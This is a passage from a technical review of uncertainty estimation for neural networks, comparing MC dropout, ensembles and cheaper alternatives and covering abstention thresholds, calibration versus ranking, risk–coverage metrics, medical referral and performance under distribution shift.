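A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but the spread of a network's outputs under dropout may not narrow if the dropout rate is fixed. Consider a network with a single weight, an input of 1 and a keep-probability of 0.5. If the training labels average 2, the fitted weight is 2. With dropout on, the output is 2 half the time and 0 half the time, which gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 × (2 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0 − 1)² = 1. The variance is 1 regardless of the number of training examples.

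Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for any number of weights d. If the mean output is μ, the standard deviation is

σ = μ · √((1 − p) / (d·p))

With 100 weights, no weight decay and the same labels, the mean is 1.98 and the standard deviation is 0.20. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples. For comparison, a Bayesian estimate of an average from labels whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000. The spread in the formula also depends on the size of the prediction, so doubling all the labels doubles the reported uncertainty.

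They also proved that, for any network and loss, training on several copies of the same dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They admit that this result is "somewhat contrived", since exact copies add no information. But a method that treats the copies as new evidence should become more certain, and dropout doesn't.

Supporters of dropout agree that a fixed rate is wrong. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) argues that the rate is part of q and has to be fitted like the rest of it. In the one-weight example, a keep-probability of 0.99 would cut the variance from 1 to 0.04. The method replaces the on/off choice for each unit with a number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to one end, then learns the rate by gradient descent along with the weights. The divergence from the prior pulls the dropout rate towards 0.5, but the objective divides this term by the number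 of training examples, so the pull weakens and the rate can fall as data accumulate.

Gal and colleagues tested this on points scattered around a straight line, using a network with three layers of 1,024 units. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. This shows that the spread can shrink, contrary to the objection, but not that it shrinks at the right speed. Osband and colleagues note that the tuned version isn't guaranteed to do so.

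Plain ensembles have a related weakness. Osband and colleagues trained one on eleven points, ten with the value 0 and the last with the value 5. The networks all fitted the data exactly, and the ensemble showed almost no uncertainty anywhere, even far from the data. They propose adding the output of a different random, untrained network to each member's output. Training makes these sums agree at the data points, but elsewhere the random networks make them differ.

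Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) also criticize the description of dropout as Bayesian. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, they argue that dropout changes the model whose posterior it is supposed to approximate. On problems simple enough to solve exactly, they found that dropout's predictive posterior gave the true model zero probability.

If dropout's spread is too wide by the same factor everywhere, this may not matter much for abstention, because the inputs keep the same ranking by uncertainty and the developer tunes the threshold anyway. A spread that fails to rise where the model lacks data is worse, because the ranking is then wrong.

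Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found this second problem. They fitted noisy curves with a gap in the middle of the training data. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network sampled with a variant of HMC both gave more uncertain predictions in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The spread of dropout's predictions was nearly constant everywhere, whether there were 15, 50 or 150 training points. When they combined dropout networks trained from several random starts, the uncertainty rose in the gap, but this requires training an ensemble.

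Djupskås and colleagues used small networks and kept the dropout rate at 0.15, so their result doesn't cover every use of dropout. In Gal and Ghahramani's test on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements, the spread did widen beyond the data with ReLU units, a common type, but stayed bounded with another type. Djupskås and colleagues also used ReLU units, so the type of unit alone can't explain why their result was different. A developer would have to check how each network behaves.

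### What each method costs

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) tests networks that replace slow engineering simulations. It reports the computation required by a five-network ensemble and by dropout with 20 runs.

| | Ensemble of five | Dropout, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Networks to train | 5 | 1 |
| Networks to store | 5 | 1 |
| Runs per input | 5 | 20 |
| Typical sampling error of the spread | 35% | 16% |

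Training with dropout takes much less compute than training an ensemble, but each prediction takes four times as many runs at these settings. For a service that handles millions of inputs, the ensemble could therefore use less compute overall. The number of dropout runs is easy to change after training, whereas enlarging the ensemble requires more training.

The last row follows from 1/√(2(n − 1)), the approximate relative error of a standard deviation estimated from n normally distributed samples. This row favours dropout but covers only the error from taking few samples. A thousand dropout runs would measure dropout's spread very precisely, but that spread could still predict the model's mistakes poorly.

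Gal and Ghahramani point out that the T runs can happen at the same time, so a prediction takes no longer than usual, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that small devices may lack the hardware for this. Memory is a bigger obstacle for ensembles, since five networks take five times the storage of one. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless says that ensembles are widely regarded as the best-performing option for large models, where HMC and similar sampling methods aren't feasible.

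Dropout requires no extra work in training only if the network already uses it. Many networks don't, and adding it can reduce accuracy. In *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025), dropout worsened a network's predictions of particle paths unless the rate was tiny, such as 0.001, which had little effect.

### Which gives the better score?

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compares the methods on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. Its AUC measures how well the uncertainty score separates wrong labels from right ones.

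| Method | AUC | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 5 runs | 0.811 | 0.24 |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 0.836 | 0.47 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 0.838 | 1.42 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.833 | 3.90 |
| Test-time augmentation, 6 runs | 0.881 | 0.86 |

Ten dropout runs matched the ensemble, and further runs added almost nothing. Ensembles had the best calibration, with an error of 0.031 against at least 0.042 for dropout, but they were no better at picking out mistakes. Test-time augmentation, which runs one network on several altered copies of the input and compares the results, was best at that. The ensemble took sixteen times as long as five dropout runs, which looks odd because running five networks once each should take about as long as five dropout runs. Some of the extra time may be overhead, such as loading the networks.

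*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared an ensemble of ten networks to dropout with learned rates on a simulated crash of a car's bumper beam. The ensemble made more accurate predictions, but its uncertainty intervals were far too narrow and contained less than half the share of true values that they should have. The dropout intervals contained the full share. Dropout took about 2.6 hours to train on a modest graphics processor, while the ensemble took about 10 hours on a much faster one.

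Other comparisons favour ensembles. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which ensembles separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty better than dropout and two related methods did. In the particle study, dropout gave higher uncertainty than the ensemble where the ensemble's was low, and lower uncertainty where it was high. Djupskås and colleagues saw the same flatness, but the particle study did not test which method's uncertainty better matched the actual errors.

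The recent tests mostly cover one task each, and several of them are regression problems, so they don't show which method is better in general. They do give reason to doubt that an ensemble always produces the better uncertainty score. If a developer wants a model to abstain on familiar data and the network already uses dropout, there is good reason to try about ten dropout runs before training four more networks. The case for an ensemble is stronger when the disagreement between predictions itself matters, because independently trained networks differ in ways that dropout samples usually don't.

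### One larger network, and cheaper substitutes

A developer with enough compute for five networks could instead use it for one larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argued that a single larger model can match an ensemble's gains in accuracy and uncertainty estimation. If so, much of an ensemble's benefit comes from better classification, and little from disagreement between its members. The argument applies to scores that a single network can supply, such as one minus the top probability. A larger network can't replace an ensemble for computing mutual information, which is always zero for a single ordinary network.

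Several methods try to get the variety of an ensemble with less memory and computation. BatchEnsemble shares one weight matrix among all the members and gives each member two short vectors that rescale its rows and columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an extra member then needs 2,000 new numbers instead of a million. Masksembles uses a fixed set of dropout patterns instead of drawing new random ones at each run. A developer can adjust how much the patterns overlap to make the method behave more like dropout or more like an ensemble.

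Other methods use a single training run. Snapshot ensembles raise and lower the size of the training steps in cycles and save a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) uses intermediate copies from ordinary training and measures how unstable the prediction for an input was across them. The thesis reports state-of-the-art results for abstention without training an ensemble. Although Fort and colleagues found that copies from one run are much alike, abstention needs only enough disagreement to rank the inputs, and the inputs on which a network kept changing its answer may well be the ones it gets wrong.

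The methods that need the least compute modify only the last layer or need only one run. A last-layer Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the final-layer weights of a trained network, using the curvature of the loss to set the width. If the loss is flat, many nearby weights fit about as well, so the curve is wide. Other methods measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still treats full ensembles as the gold standard but rates some of these distance-based methods among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with a fraction of the compute. Distance-based methods produce a single score instead of a set of predictions, so a developer who chooses one can't switch between entropy, variance and mutual information afterwards.

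## Setting the threshold for declining to answer

In selective prediction, a model declines to answer whenever an input's uncertainty score is above a threshold. Researchers measure a threshold's performance by its coverage, which is the share of inputs the model answers, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 8%, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 cases with the highest uncertainty scores. If the developer refers those 200 cases to a person, the model answers the other 800 and gets 20 wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2.5%. Referring 200 cases at random would leave the error rate at about 8%. The person also has to check 140 cases that the model had right, so whether the referrals are worthwhile depends on what they cost.

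### Weighing an error against a referral

Say an error costs 1, a referral costs c and a correct answer costs nothing. If the model answers with its top class, which has probability p, the expected cost is 1 − p. A referral costs c whatever the true label is. Answering is therefore cheaper when 1 − p < c, which means

p > 1 − c

Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, sets the threshold by comparing how bad it is to refer an input with how bad it is to make an error. If a referral is a tenth as bad as an error, the model should answer only when its top probability is above 0.9. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the model should never refer anything if a referral is more than half as bad as an error.

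In the example, answering all 1,000 cases costs 80, and referring 200 of them costs 20 + 200c, which is lower if c is below 0.3. But the rule applies to each case separately, so if c is 0.2, the model should have answered any of the 200 cases with less than a 20% chance of error.

Errors often differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that missing a cancer has a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.5. For a patient with an 8% chance of cancer, the expected loss is 0.8 for answering "healthy" and 0.92 for answering "cancer". Both are higher than 0.5, so the model should refer this patient, even though it gives "healthy" a probability of 0.92. In general, the model should refer a case when every answer has a higher expected loss than a referral.

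Many developers can't name a value for c, but they may know that selective risk has to stay below 2%, or that the staff can check only 200 cases a day. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three versions of the problem can be solved by ranking the inputs by expected cost and answering those below a threshold, with a random choice among ties if necessary. The solutions differ only in the position of the threshold.

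Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a model is right on 80% of the images it labels "cat" with a confidence of 0.9, but on 95% of those it labels "truck" with the same confidence, one threshold can't suit both classes.

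### A threshold with a guarantee

A simple way to meet a target risk is to try many thresholds on held-out data and keep the one that answers the most cases while staying under the target. The trouble is that the error rate at some threshold may be low by luck, and trying more thresholds makes this more likely. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a procedure that allows for luck:

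1. Choose a target risk r* and a small probability δ of exceeding it.
2. Take m labelled cases that played no part in training the network, and sort them by confidence.
3. Set the threshold at the middle case. Count the n cases with at least that much confidence and the e errors among them.
4. Compute an upper bound b on the true error rate, as described below.
5. If b is below r*, lower the required confidence so that the model answers more cases. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat from step 3, halving the range each time.

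The search tries k thresholds, where k is log₂ m rounded up. The bound b is the solution of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ (n choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k

The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer in n cases if the true error rate were b. A higher true rate would make so few errors even less likely. Dividing δ by k keeps the total chance of a misleading result below δ across all the thresholds tried.

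With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the search tries ten thresholds. One of them gives 20 errors in 800 answers, an error rate of 2.5%, and the bound there is about 4.3%. If the developer had fixed that threshold in advance, the bound would be 3.6%. With ten times as many cases and the same error rates, the search would give a bound of about 3.0%. Meeting a strict target takes a lot of data. At the same δ/k, even 100 answers with no errors give a bound of 5.2%.

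Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image classifiers with δ = 0.001, using the top softmax probability as the confidence score. They set thresholds on half of the held-out images, about 5,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet, and measured the results on the other half.

| Dataset and network | Target risk | Coverage | Error rate on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
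| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |

Every error rate stayed under its target, but this reduced coverage, which was low on the harder datasets. To keep errors on ImageNet below 2%, the network had to decline to classify about three images in four.

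The procedure works with any score, but a poor one leads to low coverage or may not reach the target risk at all. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, therefore compares scores by the coverage each achieves at a given target risk. The guarantee covers the average over all answered cases, so the error rate for one group of patients could still be much higher. It also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones.

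### Calibration and ranking

Chow's rule compares a probability with a penalty, so the probability has to be calibrated. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure uses only the order in which the score ranks the cases. A score can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) simulated two models that make identical predictions. The calibrated model's confidence is its true chance of being right, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The overconfident model's confidence is 0.9 plus a tenth of that chance. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the calibrated model and 0.45 for the overconfident one, but both had an AUC of 0.82 for separating right predictions from wrong ones. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.1, the overconfident model would hardly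 ever refer a case. If each model's threshold were chosen on held-out data, the two models would refer exactly the same cases.

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing which cases to refer. This happens, for example, when a model is right on 92% of cases and reports a confidence of 0.92 on every one.

Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T, mainly fixes calibration. With two classes, it can't change how images rank by confidence, because the top probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. With more classes, it sometimes does. For example, at T = 1, an image with logits 2, 1 and −10 has a top probability of 0.73, and an image with logits 2, 0 and 0 has a top probability of 0.79. At T = 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the point when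 they write that temperature scaling has no effect on detecting errors.

In experiments on CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration in three kinds of network but barely improved selective prediction. Some other calibration methods make selection worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives all predictions within a range of confidence scores the same confidence, so they can no longer be ranked against each other.

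Rabanser and Papernot also describe a way to check whether a better ranking is possible. The developer trains a second model to predict whether the classifier will be right on each input. If the second model predicts errors better than the classifier's confidence score does, the inputs or the network's internal features contain information about errors that the score leaves out.

Rounding can also spoil the ranking of predictions by confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports that very high confidence scores often round to exactly 1, which leaves them tied. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUC for detecting errors was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers. The remedy is to compute the softmax in 64-bit precision or to apply temperature scaling first.

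### Comparing scores across all thresholds

Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and selective risk, and the risk–coverage curve plots all the pairs. In the example of 1,000 cases, the curve passes through 2.5% at 80% coverage and ends at 8% at full coverage. A perfect uncertainty score would rank all 80 errors as the most uncertain cases, so its curve would stay at zero up to 92% coverage. Real scores fall short of this partly because some inputs are ambiguous, and no score can separate the ambiguous inputs the model will get wrong from those it will get right.

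The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Lower is better, and a random ranking has an AURC equal to the overall error rate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proved that, for two models of equal accuracy, one has the better risk–coverage curve throughout exactly when it has the better ROC curve throughout, so the choice between the curves often doesn't matter. When the curves cross or the accuracies differ, AURC and the area under the ROC curve can favour different models.

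*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. At low coverage the model answers few cases, so a single error among them makes selective risk very high. The paper proposes AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, where generalized risk is the number of errors among answered cases divided by the number of all cases, including declined ones.

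The table shows this difference for a model that makes one error in 100 cases. It gives both measures, averaged over the 100 possible levels of coverage, for different positions of that error in the ranking.

| Rank of the error, from most confident | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0519 | 0.0100 |
| 10th | 0.0236 | 0.0091 |
| 50th | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| 100th | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Moving the error from tenth place to first more than doubles AURC but raises AUGRC by only a tenth.

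AUGRC also has a simple formula in terms of accuracy and the AUC for detecting errors:

AUGRC = (1 − AUC) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

For the model with 92% accuracy, uncaught errors would make up 4% of all cases, averaged over all thresholds, if the ranking were random, and 0.32% if it were perfect. With an AUC of 0.9, they would make up about 1.1%.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of them. On CIFAR-10, the predictive entropy of a dropout network had a better AURC than a score from another method, although the other method had better accuracy and a better AUC. The other method's AURC was worse because it made a few very confident errors, on images that turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A developer who has already chosen a coverage level needs neither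 AURC nor AUGRC and can compare selective risk at that level.

The threshold sometimes matters more than the choice of summary. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two predictors, one simple and one more elaborate, of which regions a network had got wrong in segmented street scenes. For one network, the elaborate predictor had the higher AUC (0.842 against 0.838), but after each predictor had discarded the most suspect 10% of regions, the elaborate one was left with a higher failure rate (24.7% against 24.5%). Both differences are tiny, and the AUC pools regions from all images, while the failure rate is averaged over images.

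The elaborate predictor outperformed the entropy of the simple predictor's failure probability by 1.7 percentage points. But entropy was a weak baseline here, because a region with a 95% probability of failure has lower entropy than one with a 30% probability. A rule that discards high-entropy regions would therefore keep the region more likely to fail.

### Do ensembles and dropout rank errors better?

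An ensemble or dropout sampling can improve selective prediction in two ways. Averaging several predictions may give better probabilities and fewer errors, and disagreement between the predictions may reveal errors that are hard to detect from the top probability alone. The evidence for the benefit of averaging is much stronger.

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared a network's ordinary top probability with the variance of that probability over dropout runs. The two measures gave almost identical risk–coverage curves on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the top probability and more than 20% with the dropout variance. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied dropout only in the last fully connected layer, so the result may not extend to networks that use it throughout.

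Jaeger and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 50 dropout runs per image. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for convolutional networks tested on the same kind of data they were trained on.

| Dataset | Top probability, no dropout | Top probability, averaged over dropout runs | Mutual information from dropout runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
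| ImageNet categories (BREEDS) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 |
| Tissue slides (CAMELYON) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 |

Averaging over dropout runs helped on all six datasets, and the top probability of the average beat mutual information on each. Jaeger and colleagues are known for concluding that no published method consistently beats a "simple softmax response baseline", but they count the dropout average as one of the baselines. Averaging made results worse with a vision transformer on the wildlife photographs, where it raised the figure from 86.1 to 113.

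AURC depends on both accuracy and ranking, so these numbers don't show which improved. In *On the performance of uncertainty estimation methods*, Cattelan and Silva isolated ranking by applying several scores to the same predictions from each model. They tested ensembles of four networks and dropout with ten runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The highest class probability after averaging was at least as good as mutual information and variance over most of the risk–coverage curve, and it was the best score for ensembles on CIFAR-100.

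They conclude that ensembles do well at selective prediction partly because they make fewer mistakes to begin with. Dropout, by contrast, hardly changed accuracy, but its averaged probabilities were better for detecting errors, especially in one of the two network designs.

Rabanser and Papernot rate ensembles more highly. In their CIFAR-100 tests, ensembles of five networks came closest to the perfect risk–coverage curve, which they attribute to better ranking. But they measured closeness by subtracting the AURC of a perfect score from each method's AURC, and Traub and colleagues point out that this difference still depends on accuracy. Some of the ensembles' advantage may therefore come from making fewer errors.

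A developer who already has several networks or dropout runs should average their predictions and start by using the highest probability in that average to decide when the model should decline to answer.

### Referral in medicine

Medicine is the most common example of selective prediction. Bernhardt and colleagues cite existing tools for sorting electrocardiograms and screening mammograms that handle only cases where their confidence is high. To find out which confidence score such a tool should use, the researchers tested nine on six kinds of medical image: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina.

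The retinal images were the most detailed, at 512 by 512 pixels. The network's task was to detect sight-threatening diabetic eye disease. Bernhardt and colleagues used 35,126 images for training, 10,906 for validation and 42,670 for testing. They set the network's cut-off for reporting disease so that it wrongly flagged 20% of healthy validation images. For most of the scores, they trained five copies of the network from different random starts. They trained every network with dropout, so that any advantage of dropout sampling would come from the sampling itself.

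They graded each score by its AUC for telling right predictions from wrong ones. They also measured what share of the errors would not be referred if the threshold sent 20% of the correct predictions to a doctor. No score consistently beat the plain softmax probability, and the result was the same with two other network designs. Ensembles of three networks classified better. On the retinal images, for instance, their AUC for detecting the disease was 0.918, against 0.899 for a single network. But their scores were not consistently better at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

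The AUC for detecting errors was above 0.75 on every dataset, so referral would catch many more errors than referring cases at random. Even so, the share of errors that were not referred was very high on most datasets. A hospital could lower it by referring more patients, but doctors would then have to check more cases the network got right.

All these figures leave out the doctor's own mistakes. If doctors got 10% of the 200 referred cases in the earlier example wrong, they would add 20 errors to the model's 20, raising the error rate over all 1,000 cases from 2% to 4%. Bernhardt and colleagues cite evidence that wrong predictions can mislead even expert readers, so it may matter whether the doctor sees the model's guess. Their benchmark used images with known labels and did not follow any referrals in a clinic.

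*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) also measures referral on labelled test images and uses the top probability after calibration as its score. It divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn, training and calibrating a separate model each time. Each model has its own temperature, so the same confidence can mean different things in different models, and the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ noticeably from the average of the five separate AURCs. For the same reason, a clinic that retrains its model should choose the threshold again.

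## Checking the score on unfamiliar data

A threshold chosen on held-out data can fail when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data (a distribution shift).

The model from the last section got 80 of 1,000 cases wrong and had an error rate of 2.5% on the 800 it answered. Suppose a new camera takes blurrier pictures, and the model now gets 250 of 1,000 wrong. If the uncertainty scores rise with the errors, the model might refer 400 cases at the same threshold, 200 of them errors, leaving an error rate of 8.3% on the other 600. If the scores hardly change, it might refer 200 cases, 100 of them errors, leaving an error rate of 18.8% on the other 800. The developer could notice the first problem from the drop in coverage, but coverage would stay the same in the second case, so the problem would go unnoticed until someone checked the answers.

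*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the input looks different but still belongs to a known class, like a blurred photograph of a cat. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model never saw in training, like an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. A good model may still recognize a slightly blurred cat, so under covariate shift the score should rise only as accuracy falls. Every answer the classifier can give for the airplane is wrong, so under semantic shift the score should always be above the threshold.

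### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on shifted data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to the test images at five strengths each. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the 80 corrupted test sets exceeded.

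| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout sampling | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse with every method as the corruption grew stronger. Temperature scaling, tuned on clean images, worked well for mild corruption but much less well for severe corruption. Ensembles held up best, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks didn't help at medium or high levels of corruption, so the ensembles' advantage here wasn't just due to their size.

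Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling, but their ImageNet results support this only for calibration. Dropout did worse on the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Dropout's median score was 0.754, compared with 0.733 for the ordinary network and 0.726 for temperature scaling.

The ranking also changed with the data. Variational inference did best on rotated and shifted MNIST digits but was hard to get working on larger problems. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, the median calibration error was 9.7 points for the ordinary network, 11.3 with temperature scaling, 10.0 for the ensemble, and 8.5 with dropout.

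One test of unseen classes used DNA sequences. The classifiers learned ten classes of bacteria, then received sequences from those ten and 60 other classes. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

### Newer and larger tests

Later work confirms that good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence of good calibration after a shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large satellite-image models on pictures with added clouds. In one severe case, the calibration error was 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after. Ensembles helped only partly, while a Gaussian-process final layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

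The same thing happens when the model predicts a number. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested prediction intervals on seven datasets. On familiar data, conformal methods, which use held-out errors to set the width of the intervals, produced intervals that contained the true value about as often as intended on all seven. Under the hardest shift, every method that had to answer all inputs produced intervals that missed the true value too often.

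Ensembles don't always perform best in these tests. *Laplace Redux* (2021) found a Laplace approximation competitive with both ensembles and temperature scaling on five realistic shifts, including tumour images from new hospitals. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* recommends comparing methods at equal compute, since much of ensembles' apparent advantage comes from training several networks.

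Unseen classes remain the harder problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 ImageNet models on images from other datasets, with each threshold set so that 95% of familiar images would pass. With scores such as the top probability and entropy, over 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed, on average. If such a model received 1,000 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, it would answer 950 of the familiar images and at least 60 of the unfamiliar ones. About 6% of its answers would be wrong even if it got every familiar image right.

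They attribute this to a classifier learning only what separates its own classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, so it did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs. When they then tried to detect dogs by how far their internal features lay from those of the training images, the AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The opposite error occurs when a photograph shows several familiar objects, which makes the label uncertain even though the image is not unfamiliar. As with the digit that could be a 1 or a 7, this is a false alarm for a detector but a good reason to refer the image.

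Li and colleagues also argue that ensembles and Bayesian methods can't fix this even in principle. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior would shrink to one setting of the weights and disagreement would vanish, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. When they fitted a Bayesian last layer to more and more data, detection did get worse. But the general argument assumes that enough familiar data would determine every weight that matters. That assumption fails in Young's hidden-bit example, where no amount of familiar data removes the uncertainty about the other type of input.

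Detection improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a detector on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real developer couldn't do. Even with the largest model's features, its AUC stayed below 0.95 on the hardest dataset. Adding an "other" class worked only for inputs similar to the examples in it. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a classifier of keyboards and porcupines recognized bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice. Training a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about unrelated images improved detection of most unseen classes, but reduced accuracy on shifted images of the known classes by more than 10%. A developer may therefore have to choose which kind of shift matters more.

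### Growing confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that networks built from ReLU units almost always become more confident rather than less when an input moves far enough from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged.

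Suppose a network classifies animals as rabbits or cats by weight alone, and its training animals weigh between 1 and 6 kg. It has one ReLU unit, h = max(0, x − 2), where x is the weight in kilograms. The logit for "cat" is h and the logit for "rabbit" is always 1.

- At 3 kg, both logits are 1, so each class has a probability of 0.5.
- At 5 kg, the logits are 3 and 1, and the probability of "cat" is 0.88.
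- At 50 kg, the logits are 48 and 1, and the probability of "cat" is below 1 by less than 10⁻²⁰.

The network therefore assigns a probability of almost 1 to a 50 kg sheep being a cat. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would still leave the probability above 0.999999. An ensemble wouldn't help either if all its members had learned that heavier animals are cats, because their predictions would agree.

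The general proof works the same way. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, in each of which every logit is a linear function of the input. An input that keeps moving outward in a straight line eventually stays in one region, where the lead of the logit with the steepest slope keeps growing. The exception is a region where two logits have identical slopes. This happens below 2 kg in the example, where the probability of "rabbit" stays at 0.73 however light the animal is. Hein and colleagues think such ties are very unlikely throughout the outer regions of a normally trained network.

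Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

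Without any scaling, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its own test images, 83% on noise and 80% on house numbers. The individual values still overlapped so much that a threshold passing 95% of CIFAR-10 images also passed 82% of the noise. Training the network to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence, lowered the averages to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers without increasing the test error. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look more like the training images, average confidence stayed at 76%.

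### When false alarms have to be rare

For a detector of unfamiliar inputs, a false positive is a familiar input that it flags as unfamiliar. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) argue that real systems often need a false-positive rate of 1% or less, and that tests should focus on that range.

The table compares the top probability of a single network with the mutual information of five networks, run with and without dropout. It gives the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates up to 1%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

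| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Top probability | Five networks | Five networks with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
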